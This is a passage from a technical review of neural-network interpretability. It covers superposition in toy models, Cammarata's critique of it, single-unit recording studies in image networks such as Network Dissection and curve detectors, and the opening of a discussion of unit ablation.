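L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′)²

where the sum runs over all inputs and features, and Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

In one experiment, a network had 5 dimensions in which to represent 20 features, each 30% less important than the one before. Without the ReLU, the network represented the five most important features at right angles to one another and dropped the other fifteen. With the ReLU, it did the same as long as every feature was always active. As the features became active less often, the network represented more of them, in directions that overlapped. The less important features overlapped first, and the most important ones kept their own dimensions until the features were very rarely active.

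Representing a feature lowers the network's loss because the network can then reconstruct that feature. But if two features' directions are not at right angles, reading one picks up some of the other, and this interference raises the loss. Without a ReLU, the network can never lower its loss by representing more than m features. A ReLU changes this trade-off because it turns negative readings into zero, so negative interference adds nothing to the loss when only one feature is active.

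Five equally important features in two dimensions make a good worked case. They settle at the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. The overlap between two directions of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for the rest. If feature 1 is active at full strength and the others are absent, the readings before the ReLU are

1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31

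The ReLU removes the negative readings, but features 2 and 5 still read 0.31 when they should read zero. A bias of −0.31 would remove these too, but it would also lower the true reading to 0.69. Lengthening the directions corrects this. If it multiplies every overlap by 1.45 and the bias is −0.45, the true reading is 1.45 − 0.45 = 1 and features 2 and 5 read 0.45 − 0.45 = 0.

With this repair, a feature active at half strength reads 0.28 instead of 0.5, and one weaker than about 0.31 reads zero. That is presumably why the trained networks used only a slight negative bias. Features that coincide are a worse problem. If features 1 and 3 are both at full strength, each reads zero, while feature 2, which is absent, reads 0.45. How much this matters depends on how often features coincide. Two or more do so on 2.3% of inputs if each feature is active 5% of the time, and on 81% if each is active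 half the time.

The change from one arrangement to another can be sudden. Elhage and colleagues isolated this change in a network with two features and only one dimension to represent them. The network can represent only one feature, or it can represent both in opposite directions, so that a positive value means feature 1 and a negative value means feature 2. The second arrangement works perfectly unless both features are active, in which case only the difference between them remains.

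Let p = 1 − S be the chance that a feature is active, and let the importances be 1 and I. If the network ignores feature 2 and always guesses its average, the expected loss is

I(p/3 − p²/4)

If it puts the features at opposite ends with no bias, the expected loss is

(1 + I)p²/6

Suppose that I is 0.5. When the features are active 10% of the time, ignoring feature 2 gives a loss of 0.015 and sharing gives 0.0025. When they are active 80% of the time, ignoring it gives 0.053 and sharing gives 0.16. The two losses are equal at 44%, where the better arrangement switches abruptly. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, by analogy with ice turning to water. In a comment published with their paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind exactly solved a version without biases. He found that some transitions are smooth, and that the two features may share nearly the same direction when both are common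 and important.

There is a limit to how much a layer can hold in this way. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, which might suggest almost unlimited room. But the network must also be able to recover the features when several are active together. Elhage and colleagues borrow a bound from compressed sensing, the mathematics of reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements, according to which m must grow at least in proportion to

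n · p · log(1/p)

For a given p, then, the number of features can grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions. The limit is still higher for rarer features: it is nearly seven times as high when features are active 0.1% of the time instead of 1%.

### From directions to units

Rotating the pentagon to any angle leaves the network's output unchanged, because the squeezed layer has no nonlinearity of its own. The pentagon therefore doesn't show whether features line up with single units. To give the layer a privileged basis, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to it. They used ten features and five units, and for each case they show, they trained 1,000 networks and kept the one with the lowest loss.

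| Chance that a feature is active | Features with a unit of their own | Features that share units |
|---|---:|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | none |
| 20% to 50% | 3 | 3, across two units |
| 15% | 2 | 5, across three units |
| 12% | 1 | 6, across four units |
| 5% to 8% | 0 | 8, across five units |
| 4% or less | 0 | 10, each with its own pair of units |

Five units form exactly ten pairs, so the last row has a pair for every feature. In several of the middle rows, the same layer contains both dedicated and shared units. The experiment has a serious weakness, though, because its task doesn't need the extra ReLU. When Elhage and colleagues let the units have biases, training pushed the units into the range where the ReLU does nothing.

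Their next network had to compute the absolute value of each feature, which requires the nonlinearity. This takes two units per feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The network had 40 units, enough to handle 20 features separately, but it received 100 features. When each feature was active 30% of the time, every unit handled a single feature. At 3%, a few units handled many unimportant features, and at 0.1% every unit was highly polysemantic.

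In between, many units had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. The main feature produces nearly all of such a unit's strongest activations, and the other features produce only weaker ones. An experimenter who looked at the top images would call the unit a specialist, just as they would overlook the wedding dresses in the snow unit.

Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced several of the results, so the toy networks do behave as described. But Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. When they invented the data, they assumed that features are rare, that some matter more than others and that there are more useful features than units.

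### Mixed responses without superposition

Researchers had noticed units with mixed responses long before this. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the observation in machine learning to Nguyen and colleagues, who described "multifaceted" neurons in 2016, and notes that neuroscientists call the same thing mixed selectivity. Superposition is one possible cause, but is easy to confuse with a code that is merely distributed.

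Suppose a layer of two units represents snow as (0.71, 0.71) and sand as (0.71, −0.71). Each unit helps represent both features, so each is polysemantic. The two directions are at right angles, so the next layer can read either feature without interference from the other. There are two features and two dimensions, so nothing is in superposition. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) gives this kind of rotation as a cause of polysemantic neurons separate from superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* adds that a network might represent features nonlinearly, or build its representations compositionally without having separate features.

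Finding units that respond to several things isn't enough to show that superposition is present. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, also requires that the feature directions are not at right angles and that a stated decoder can recover the features. The strongest evidence would be more recoverable features than the layer has units.

Scherlis and colleagues asked how a network should divide its limited dimensions among features. They define the capacity of feature i as

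Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

A feature's capacity is the fraction of a dimension that it gets, from 0 to 1, and the capacities of all features cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions. When five features are arranged as a pentagon in two dimensions, each has a capacity of 1/(1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²), or 0.4, so together they use up both dimensions.

In the best division of capacity, a little more capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature that shares dimensions with others. Some features are so important that more capacity would reduce the loss by more than that amount even when they already have a full dimension, so they get exactly 1, the maximum. Others would reduce the loss by less than that amount even with their first bit of capacity, so they get 0.

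Scherlis and colleagues worked this out for a network that adds up the squares of its features, each multiplied by its importance. The answer depends on the kurtosis k, a measure of how much a feature's variation comes from rare, extreme values. If k is 3 or less, every feature is either fully represented or ignored. For larger k, the capacity of a feature with importance v is

C = ((k − 1)/(k − 3)) · (v/λ) − 2/(k − 3)

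with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1. The threshold λ takes whatever value makes the capacities add up to the number of dimensions. For example, suppose that k is 11 and that two dimensions must serve features with importances of 1.2, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1. Then λ is 1, and the features get capacities of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The most important has a dimension to itself, the middle two share one, and the network ignores the last.

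However, a feature with its own dimension does not necessarily have its own unit. Rotating the space of unit activations changes neither capacity nor this network's output. Although the network squares each unit separately, its output is the plain sum of the squares, so it has no preferred axes. For example, activations of 1 and −1 give a sum of 2, as do activations of about 1.41 and 0. The theory therefore explains which features share dimensions better than it explains which units represent only one feature.

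Some units may be polysemantic by accident. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) studied networks with at least as many units as features, where every feature could have had its own unit. Random initial weights can push several features towards the same unit, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* explains that noise or a penalty favouring sparse activity can then keep them there. According to *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a constant fraction of features end up sharing units in this way, even when there are more units than features.

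A rough calculation suggests that features could end up sharing a unit by chance. If 100 features each landed on one of 100 units at random, about 26 units would have two or more features and about 37 would have none. The mathematics is for simplified networks, but Lecomte and colleagues also observed the effect in trained ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* mentions dropout, a form of noise that switches units off at random during training, as a possible reason for a network to spread one feature over several units.

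Adding units to a network should reduce polysemanticity if the cause is a shortage of units, but may leave much of it in place if it arises by chance.

### The case against superposition

Cammarata helped propose superposition, but in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* he argued that it was the wrong explanation for the examples that had made people believe in it. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

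He proposes "recursive generalization" as an alternative to superposition, in which a unit first learns one pattern and then branches into neighbouring ones. One unit in a language model first learned to detect "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who examined only the trained unit might find two triggers that seem unrelated, without seeing that one led to the other during training.

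His best-known case is a unit in InceptionV1, a 2014 image network, that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. For years researchers cited it as a clear example of arbitrary mixing, but Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. Although it is easy to invent a common label after the fact, this one also fits other images. IBTimes UK reports that the unit responds to V-shaped flames and that rounded shapes reduce its activation, and Hindustan Times reports that it fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* says that a revision of 30 October describes the unit as still detecting cats and cars, with the V as their common feature, which is a more modest claim than that it detects only Vs.

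Cammarata also withdraws his claim about the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition in 2020. He and Chris Olah had found a car feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread into several dog units, and they thought this stored the feature for later units to read. He now says that no later unit reads that combination. If he is right, the example fails, because a feature in superposition is useful only if something recovers it. He knows of no other published circuit with the proposed structure.

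His most important evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. He and his colleagues could interpret almost none of the units in the original network's last layer. He kept the network's size and training data the same but added existing architectural improvements meant to help deep layers learn, and he reports that 99% to 100% of the last layer's units are now easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the small ones, a single unit responded to many kinds of car, while the large ones had separate units for particular kinds.

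This counts against one explanation based on the toy models. Elhage and colleagues had suggested that InceptionV1's later layers are more polysemantic because high-level features, such as floppy ears, are rarer than edges. Cammarata kept the same images, so the features were presumably about as rare, yet most of the polysemanticity disappeared. Rarity and a shortage of units therefore can't fully explain the polysemanticity in that network.

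It is weaker evidence against superposition in general. Scherlis and colleagues had already found that polysemanticity is more common in some architectures than in others, so changing the architecture might have reduced superposition rather than shown that there was none. The broad car units don't rule out superposition either. In one of Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, features that always appeared together merged into a single direction when they were not rare enough for the network to represent separately. A small network might well group its cars in this way and still use superposition for features that rarely occur together.

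The two explanations are also hard to tell apart by looking at which features are grouped together. Elhage and colleagues found that correlations between features strongly influence how superposition groups them, so the groupings need not be random or change each time someone retrains the network. Features that never occur together tend to take opposite directions, and features that do occur together lie side by side if there is no room to separate them. A grouping that makes sense to a human is therefore compatible with superposition.

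Cammarata acknowledges that the share of units with one job depends on whether weaker activations are counted. Judging by the strongest activations, he estimates that about 97% of the language-model units he has studied closely are not arbitrary mixtures, though the samples are small. In the absolute-value network, however, units with several features also looked specialised at their strongest activations, so this evidence is consistent with a unit having either one feature or several. Cammarata replies that weak activations mostly bring in related things, as when a unit for the *Titanic* responds a little to other voyages and to steam engines. He also blames the tools, one of which covered only the preceding text and so did not show that some of this unit's apparently unrelated activations occurred just before the word "boat".

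InceptionV1 itself provides some contrary evidence. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers and found detectors for curves at orientations that no single unit seemed to cover. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic units into simpler features. Cammarata's architectural explanation concerns the late layers, so it doesn't obviously account for these early-layer findings. But a missing curve detector could also be an ordinary combination of the units for neighbouring orientations, and finding a readable direction doesn't show that the layer holds more features than it has units.

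Goodfire's own follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, 2026), is more cautious than the essay's title. It reports that most of the neurons studied have one dominant function but that "some neurons are genuinely polysemantic".

The toy models prove that training can produce superposition when features are rare and units are scarce, but they don't measure how much superposition there is in a large network. Cammarata's evidence comes from real networks, but it consists largely of his own judgements about what counts as one job. His case that some famous examples were misread is more convincing than his case that superposition is absent. Even if branching explains nearly every mixed unit, a unit that responds to both "iy" and "do it yourself" still has more than one trigger, and later layers still have to distinguish them.

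## What single units in image networks respond to

Most of what researchers know about units in image networks comes from recordings, which also started the dispute over the cat-and-car unit. The basic procedure has changed little since the early 2010s, but studies differ in how strictly they check what the images that activate a unit most have in common.

### Faces, buildings and lamps

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, asked whether a network could develop something like a grandmother cell from unlabelled pictures. They trained a nine-layer autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, on one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. Faces were not especially common in the frames, and a standard face detector found them in fewer than 3% of the sampled patches.

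They then tested every neuron as a face detector on 37,000 other images, 13,026 of which showed faces. For each neuron, they tried 20 evenly spaced cut-offs between its lowest and highest activation and kept the one that best separated faces from everything else. The best neuron classified 81.7% of the images correctly. Answering "no face" every time would score 64.8%, so the neuron reduced errors from 13,026 to about 6,800.

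Choosing the best neuron and cut-off on the test images inflates the score, but probably not by much, because the best neuron in the same network with random weights scored only 67.0%. The neuron's selectivity seems to come from the faces in the videos. When Le and colleagues removed every training image in which the face detector found a face and retrained the network, the best score fell to 72.5%, slightly below the 74% they got by comparing each test image with a single well-chosen patch from the training images. Other neurons scored 76.7% for human bodies and about 75% for cat faces.

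The neuron misclassifies nearly one image in five, so it is much less reliable than Lettvin's mother cells were supposed to be. It also responds to faces in general, which makes it more like the cells Gross found in monkeys. Its selectivity may partly come from a training penalty that favoured sparse activity, which ordinary image classifiers don't have.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, trained a convolutional network to distinguish 205 kinds of place, such as bedrooms and bookshops. The training images had labels for the whole scene but not for the objects in it. The researchers then looked for units that detected objects.

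"Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs" located the part of an image that excited a unit by making about 5,000 copies of the image, each with a small patch covered in a different position, and measuring how much the activation changed. Online workers then looked at the relevant regions of the 60 images that excited the unit most, named the common theme and marked any images that didn't fit it. The unit's precision is the share of images that did fit. Around 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 75%. In early layers the themes were mostly colours and simple shapes, and in later layers they were more often objects and scenes.

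In the last convolutional stage, 141 of the 256 channels detected objects. Of these, 15 detected buildings, 9 detected people and 6 detected lamps, with each of the six responding to a different kind of lamp. A network with the same architecture, trained on ImageNet (over a million photographs sorted into 1,000 mostly object categories), had 15 channels for dogs. None of these channels was the only one to detect its subject, although one might be the only one to detect something narrower, such as a certain shape of table lamp.

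The number of units that responded to an object depended more on how useful the object was for telling scenes apart than on how common it was. The number of units had a correlation of 0.54 with how often the object appeared in scenes, and 0.84 with the number of scene categories for which it was the most informative object. This makes sense because the network was trained to classify scenes, and a bed is better evidence of a bedroom than a wall is.

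### Are random directions just as good?

Both studies took for granted that a single unit is a better place to look than some arbitrary combination of units. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had already challenged that assumption with a simple control. Instead of looking for the images with the highest activation aᵢ on unit i, they looked for those with the highest value of

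v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … + vₙaₙ

where the weights v₁ to vₙ were random. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the top images for one unit shared a rounded lower stroke. The top images for a random direction also had something in common, such as a loop at the lower left. The same was true of AlexNet, the 2012 network that made deep learning popular for recognising photographs. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole rather than in single units, which is much what the distributed-representation view would predict.

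A random direction could look meaningful because of the units it combines. Suppose one unit responds to dogs and another to grass, and their random weights are 0.8 and 0.6. The highest-scoring images will show dogs on grass, and an observer might say that the direction detects dogs on lawns. This shared theme comes from the two units, and it would disappear further down the ranking, where there are dogs on sofas and lawns without dogs.

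Szegedy and colleagues judged the themes by eye, using only the top images. They had no score for how well a theme fitted, so they couldn't tell whether units were slightly or much better than random directions.

### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues devised such a score in *Network Dissection* (2017). They first assembled images in which people had labelled 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. For most concepts, the labels mark exactly which pixels show them.

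For each channel, they ran all the images through the network and found the activation level that the channel exceeded at only 0.5% of positions. They enlarged the channel's coarse map to the size of the image and marked the pixels above that level. This gave them a mask, which they compared with the pixels labelled "lamp", "sky" and so on. The score is the intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = (pixels in both the mask and the concept) / (pixels in either)

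For example, suppose that a channel's mask covers 20 pixels of a photograph, a lamp covers 30, and they overlap on 10. Together they cover 40 pixels, so the IoU for that photograph is 10/40, or 0.25. In a second photograph, which shows a chair and no lamp, the mask also covers 20 pixels. The method adds up the pixels over all the photographs before dividing, so the score falls to 10/60, or 0.17. A channel that responds to many things besides lamps therefore gets a low score for lamps, even if its strongest responses are all to lamps.

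Bau and colleagues counted a channel as a detector if its highest score for any concept exceeded 0.04, and labelled it with only that concept. They then counted the different concepts that had at least one detector, and called this the number of unique detectors. Fifteen channels labelled "building" would therefore count as one unique detector.

The cut-off of 0.04 is lenient. If the mask and the concept cover the same number of pixels, a channel can pass with 8% of its mask on the concept. For small objects this is still far above chance. If the mask and the object each covered 0.5% of the pixels, only 0.5% of the mask would land on the object by chance. For large objects or regions, the cut-off can be too strict. If sky covered 20% of the pixels and the mask covered 0.5%, the score would be at most 0.025, even if the whole mask lay on sky. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off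 changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

They also asked people to check the automatic labels. Raters accepted 71% of these labels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, compared with 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, compared with 82% of the human labels. The automatic labels did worse there partly because the concept list had too few simple patterns.

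To test Szegedy's claim, Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the activation space of that layer's 256 channels in a version of AlexNet trained on scenes, so that each new "channel" was a random mixture of the old ones. The number of unique detectors fell by 80%, and by less with smaller rotations. If every direction were as meaningful as a single unit, the number should have stayed about the same.

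The rotation destroys no information, because the next layer could reverse it. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, confirmed that a network can learn from the rotated activations. They froze the lower layers of an AlexNet with 50.3% accuracy and retrained the upper ones from scratch. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with rotated ones. They repeated the count ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and it dropped sharply in both.

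This contradicts Szegedy and colleagues on one point, since single channels line up with nameable concepts much better than random directions do, as one would expect where the architecture gives a layer a privileged basis. The longer paper also suggests why visual inspection missed this difference. The top images for one rotated direction looked like a consistent set of heads, but across the whole dataset that direction overlapped with heads less than the best single channel did. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), which removed units instead of recording their responses, likewise found that units were more specific to particular classes than random directions were.

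Network Dissection leaves other parts of Szegedy and colleagues' challenge unanswered. It needs activation maps, so it applies only to convolutional layers, while their challenge concerned the last layer of features before the output. It also compares channels with random directions, but a direction chosen to match a concept might have a higher overlap score than any single channel, and the same score could be used to test this. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), a framework for checking the labels that researchers give to units, counts anything that returns one number per input as a unit, including neurons, channels, directions and autoencoder features.

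The number of detectors varied a good deal with training. Networks trained on scenes had more than networks trained on objects. Networks that learned without human labels had many texture detectors but few object detectors, and one that learned to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its inputs had no colour. Batch normalisation, a technique that rescales activations during training, greatly reduced the count while accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%. Tripling the number of channels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer to 768 produced many more unique detectors at about the same accuracy, but a further increase to 2,048 channels added few. A network's accuracy therefore does not determine how many specialised channels it has, and the count in one network is a poor guide to the count in another.

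What a channel detects can also change with further training. When Zhou and colleagues took a network trained on objects and continued training it on scenes, 139 of the 256 channels kept their labels. Another channel switched from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls. When a channel changed, its old and new subjects often shared a shape, texture or colour, which is loosely consistent with Cammarata's later idea that units branch out into neighbouring patterns.

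### Curves, cats and cars

Counting detectors in this way assigns each channel one label without examining it closely. According to Elhage and colleagues, doubts about interpretable neurons led some researchers to study a few neurons in extreme detail instead. The best-known case is a family of units in an early layer of InceptionV1 that respond to curves. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives seven arguments that these units really detect curves.

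Four of the arguments that these units detect curves rely on recordings of their activations. Feature visualisation, which adjusts an image to maximise a unit's activation, reliably produces curves. The photographs that activate the units most contain curves at the expected angle. The units respond to artificial curves but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. When a researcher gradually rotates a photograph, one unit's response fades as the response of the unit for the next orientation grows, so together the units cover every orientation.

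The other three arguments depend on the weights. The incoming weights form a recognisable curve detector, with strong positive weights along the shape of the curve. The outgoing weights connect to units for circles, spirals and other things with curves. Olah and colleagues also set the weights by hand according to their account of how the units work, and the resulting units behaved much like the originals. This result is unusually strong evidence for the account, since a wrong one would probably not have produced a working copy. Cammarata, Goh and others describe the construction in a separate article, *Curve Circuits* (2021).

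*Curve Detectors*, another article that Cammarata co-wrote, examines a single unit, number 379 in layer 3b. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, sampled equally from each range of activation, without seeing the activations. When the unit fired strongly, the image nearly always contained a curve at the correct angle. Images that produced weaker responses more often contained imperfect curves, such as ones that were too flat. Simple drawings of curves activated the unit up to 24 standard deviations more strongly than the average image did.

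The weak responses are harder to judge. The unit fires on about 11% of the images, mostly weakly, and Cammarata could see no curve in many of the images with weak responses. The article argues that counting images gives weak responses too much importance, so it weights each response by its size. One activation of 10 then counts as much as ten activations of 1. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the unit's activity.

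That leaves 45% for images labelled as something else. The article attributes this to noisy images and labelling errors, because further visualisations showed faint curves in many of the images. Cammarata had also looked at so many curves that he began to see afterimages. The explanation is plausible, but it uses the unit's response to correct the labels that were supposed to test the unit. The article also claims that curve detectors have no meaningful second function, but its experiments show at most that any such function is rare.

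*Zoom In* also discusses the cat-and-car unit, and reports that it responds to cat legs too. In 2020 Olah and colleagues were emphatic that its triggers had nothing in common. Feature visualisation showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, "not some subtle shared feature". Cammarata, who now favours the V shape, was one of the co-authors, and the unit hasn't changed since. Even well-studied recordings can thus support opposite answers to whether a unit has one subject, and the only way to choose between them is to test new images for which they predict different responses, such as V-shaped flames.

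The same difficulty affects the multimodal units that Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2021 in CLIP, a network that learns to match pictures with captions. The top images and feature visualisations for their Spider-Man unit show convincingly that the unit responds to more than a visual pattern, since it also responds to writing, as the Halle Berry neuron does. But its triggers share a single subject only if that subject is defined loosely enough to include an animal, a written word and a comic-book hero.

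### How selective are the most selective units?

The number of units that count as specialised also depends on the measure of selectivity. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) compared several measures on more than 5,000 units from AlexNet's last three hidden layers, using the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. Bowers, the defender of grandmother cells, was a co-author.

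One unit, number 1199 in the layer called fc6, looks like an excellent detector of Monarch butterflies if one examines only its top images.

| Measure for unit 1199 | Result |
|---|---:|
| Monarchs among the 60 images that excite it most | 59 of 60 |
| Share of all 1,241 Monarchs that are in this top 60 | 5% |
| Share of Monarchs for which its activation is exactly zero | 5.8% |
| Informedness (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) | 0.82 |
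| Share of images above its best cut-off that are not Monarchs | about 99% |

A score of 59 out of 60 easily meets the standard that Zhou and colleagues used in 2014. But 60 images are less than 0.01% of the total, and butterflies appear across the unit's whole range of activations, including zero. Gale and colleagues also measured what share of a class's images activate a unit more strongly than any image from another class. For a true localist unit, that share would be 100%. The highest share they found for a hidden unit was 8%, for another Monarch unit, so none of the units was localist.

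The last row of the table gives what Gale and colleagues call a false-alarm rate. It is the share of the selected images that are wrong, so it depends heavily on how rare the target is and can be high even for an informative unit. Informedness, by contrast, is the share of Monarchs above the cut-off minus the share of other images above it. Suppose a unit's cut-off lets through 90% of the Monarchs and 8% of the other photographs, for an informedness of 0.82. That is about 1,100 Monarchs and 57,600 other images, so 98% of the selected images are wrong even though the unit rejects 92% of everything that isn't a Monarch. The unit carries a lot of information about Monarchs but couldn't identify one by itself.

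Another reason for caution is that Gale and colleagues tested units against ImageNet's own categories. A unit that responded perfectly to orange and black wings would fail as a Monarch detector, because other insects and perhaps some umbrellas would excite it too. Gale and colleagues suggest that unit 1199 similarly responds to some unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs than in other things. Their results are therefore strong evidence against units for whole objects, but much weaker evidence against specialised units in general.

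They also examined the three units with the highest Network Dissection scores for "bus", in three other networks. On average, buses activated these units more than other things did, but none of the units reached the 75% standard on its top 60 images. A unit can thus have the best overlap score for "bus" in its network and still be a poor bus detector.

Bowers and others had earlier found perfectly selective units in small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and carry information forward. These units appeared when a network had to remember several words at once, but not when it learned words one at a time, as the binding problem would suggest. An image classifier names only one thing per photograph, so it has less need of dedicated units. However, Gale and colleagues admit that the recurrent networks were also much smaller, which could instead explain the difference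 between the two kinds of network.

### Synthetic images and human judges

Unlike top images, feature visualisation does not depend on what a dataset happens to contain. Olah and colleagues also argue that it establishes cause, because everything in the final image is there to make the unit fire. However, it shows only what excites the unit, and the image may be unlike anything the network normally receives. Adjusting the pixels freely tends to produce uninterpretable noise, so researchers add constraints that favour natural-looking pictures, and some of what an observer recognises may come from those constraints. *Curve Detectors* also raises the concern that a unit might behave quite differently at ordinary levels of activation than at the extreme.

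Gale and colleagues tested such images on about 330 volunteers. For each of 3,299 AlexNet units, they generated 100 images, using a second network to make them look realistic, and asked whether the images had an object, an animal or a place in common. The volunteers answered yes 71% of the time for output units, which designers assign to categories, and about 22% and 21% of the time for units in the two hidden layers tested. For 59% of output units, at least 80% of viewers agreed that there was a common object, compared with only 4% and 3% of units in the two hidden layers.

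These last figures can't be compared directly with the 60% of units that passed in the 2014 study of scenes, because the two studies used different tests. The workers in 2014 saw real photographs and could name any theme, including a colour or a texture. Gale and colleagues told their volunteers to answer no if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, so even a unit that detected curves perfectly would have failed.

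Viewers sometimes also agreed on an object that was not what the unit responded to in photographs. When they agreed about a hidden unit, their answer matched the category of its most activating photograph only 34% of the time in one layer and 23% in the other, compared with 95% in the output layer. Everyone saw dogs in one hidden unit's images, and its most activating photograph was of a retriever, but the category with the highest average activation was "monitor".

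A stricter test requires people to predict what a unit will do. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes one based on a 2021 design by Zimmermann and colleagues. Participants study synthetic images for a unit, then see two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and choose the copy that excites the unit more. They can less easily pass by inventing a plausible theme, because a vague or mistaken theme will lead to wrong predictions. The 2025 version compared ways of making the synthetic images. It used only units from the output layer, so it did not show whether hidden units have clear roles.

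Colin and Goetschalckx (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested how well people could interpret features of six vision transformers, which are image networks built like language models. In one test, people predicted where in a new image a feature would respond; in the other, they described what it represented. The analysis covers 13,400 responses from 377 participants. Two of the networks were trained on labelled images, and four were foundation models, which are large general-purpose networks, including a version of CLIP. People found the foundation models' features consistently harder to interpret than those of labelled-image networks of the same size. A network's interpretability did not correlate with its performance on any task the study examined.

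The two tests ranked the networks in much the same order, so the result probably doesn't depend on which test was used. It also limits what we can conclude from the Spider-Man unit, because a network can contain a few striking units and still be hard to interpret as a whole. The result is consistent with the rotation test, in which the number of interpretable channels fell sharply while accuracy hardly changed.

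### Responding to something and using it

After the rotation, the retrained layers classified scenes almost as well as before, although few of the channels they received still lined up with a concept. They must have used information spread over many channels. So if a recording study finds a lamp channel in an ordinary network, it can't show that later layers get their information about lamps from that channel, since combinations of other channels may carry the same information.

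The weights connecting curve units to circle and spiral units give some indication that the network uses information about curves, because they show a route by which it could reach the output. They don't show how much the output would change without this route, since other routes may carry the same information.

In 2014, Zhou and colleagues repeatedly removed the part of each scene photograph that mattered least to the correct label, stopping just before the network got the scene wrong. The bed was still there in 87% of bedrooms. This shows that the network relies on seeing a bed, but not that it relies on any of the units that detect beds, because the experiment did not disable any units.

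## What happens when units are removed or altered

To find out whether a network relies on its bed detectors, researchers have to disable them and see which photographs it then gets wrong. If accuracy falls, the network was using those units. If accuracy holds steady, the network may still have been using them, because they may be redundant, as the three snow units were.

### Duplicates and partners

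Suppose two units respond identically to snow, each adds 5 points to the "snow" label, and the runner-up label scores 4. The network can lose either unit and still label every snowy photograph correctly, but it gets them all wrong if it loses both. If each unit adds only 3 points, the network needs both.

| Units removed | Score for "snow" with duplicates (5 points each) | Score for "snow" with partners (3 points each) |
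|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10, correct | 6, correct |
| Either one | 5, correct | 3, wrong |
| Both | 0, wrong | 0, wrong |

Adding up the damage from single removals would attribute none of the network's accuracy on snow to the duplicates and 200% of it to the partners. The damage from removing a unit is therefore a poor measure of its contribution.

Cumulative ablation, which removes more and more units and tracks how accuracy falls, can reveal units that duplicate each other's work. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, preferred it because most networks have more units than they need, so removing one often has a negligible effect. They cite experiments by Meyes and colleagues in which removing a pair of units together often did more damage than the sum of removing each alone, as one would expect of duplicates. The order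 of removal still matters, because a duplicate looks vital only once its counterpart is gone, so experimenters often average over many random orders.

Researchers also have to choose what a removed unit should output. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tried both zero and the unit's average activation on convolutional networks in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*. The average did significantly more damage, although it seems the gentler choice. One possible reason is that a selective ReLU unit usually outputs zero. If a unit that responds to snow outputs 10 for one photograph in ten and 0 for the rest, its average is 1, a value it never produces. Fixing its output at 1 would give later units weak evidence of snow in every photograph. Amjad and colleagues, however, found a few cases in which the average was slightly less harmful. The experiments on image networks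 described below all used zero.

### Are selective units important?

Morcos and colleagues tested whether the most selective units are also the most important. They used three networks: a small fully connected one for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), an 11-layer convolutional one for small photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10), and a 50-layer residual one for ImageNet. For each unit, or each whole channel in the convolutional networks, they calculated a class-selectivity index:

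selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that excites it most, and μ_rest is its average over all the other classes. The index runs from 0, for a unit that responds equally to every class, to 1, for a unit that responds to only one. A unit that averages 5.0 for snow and 0.2 for the other classes scores 4.8/5.2, or 0.92.

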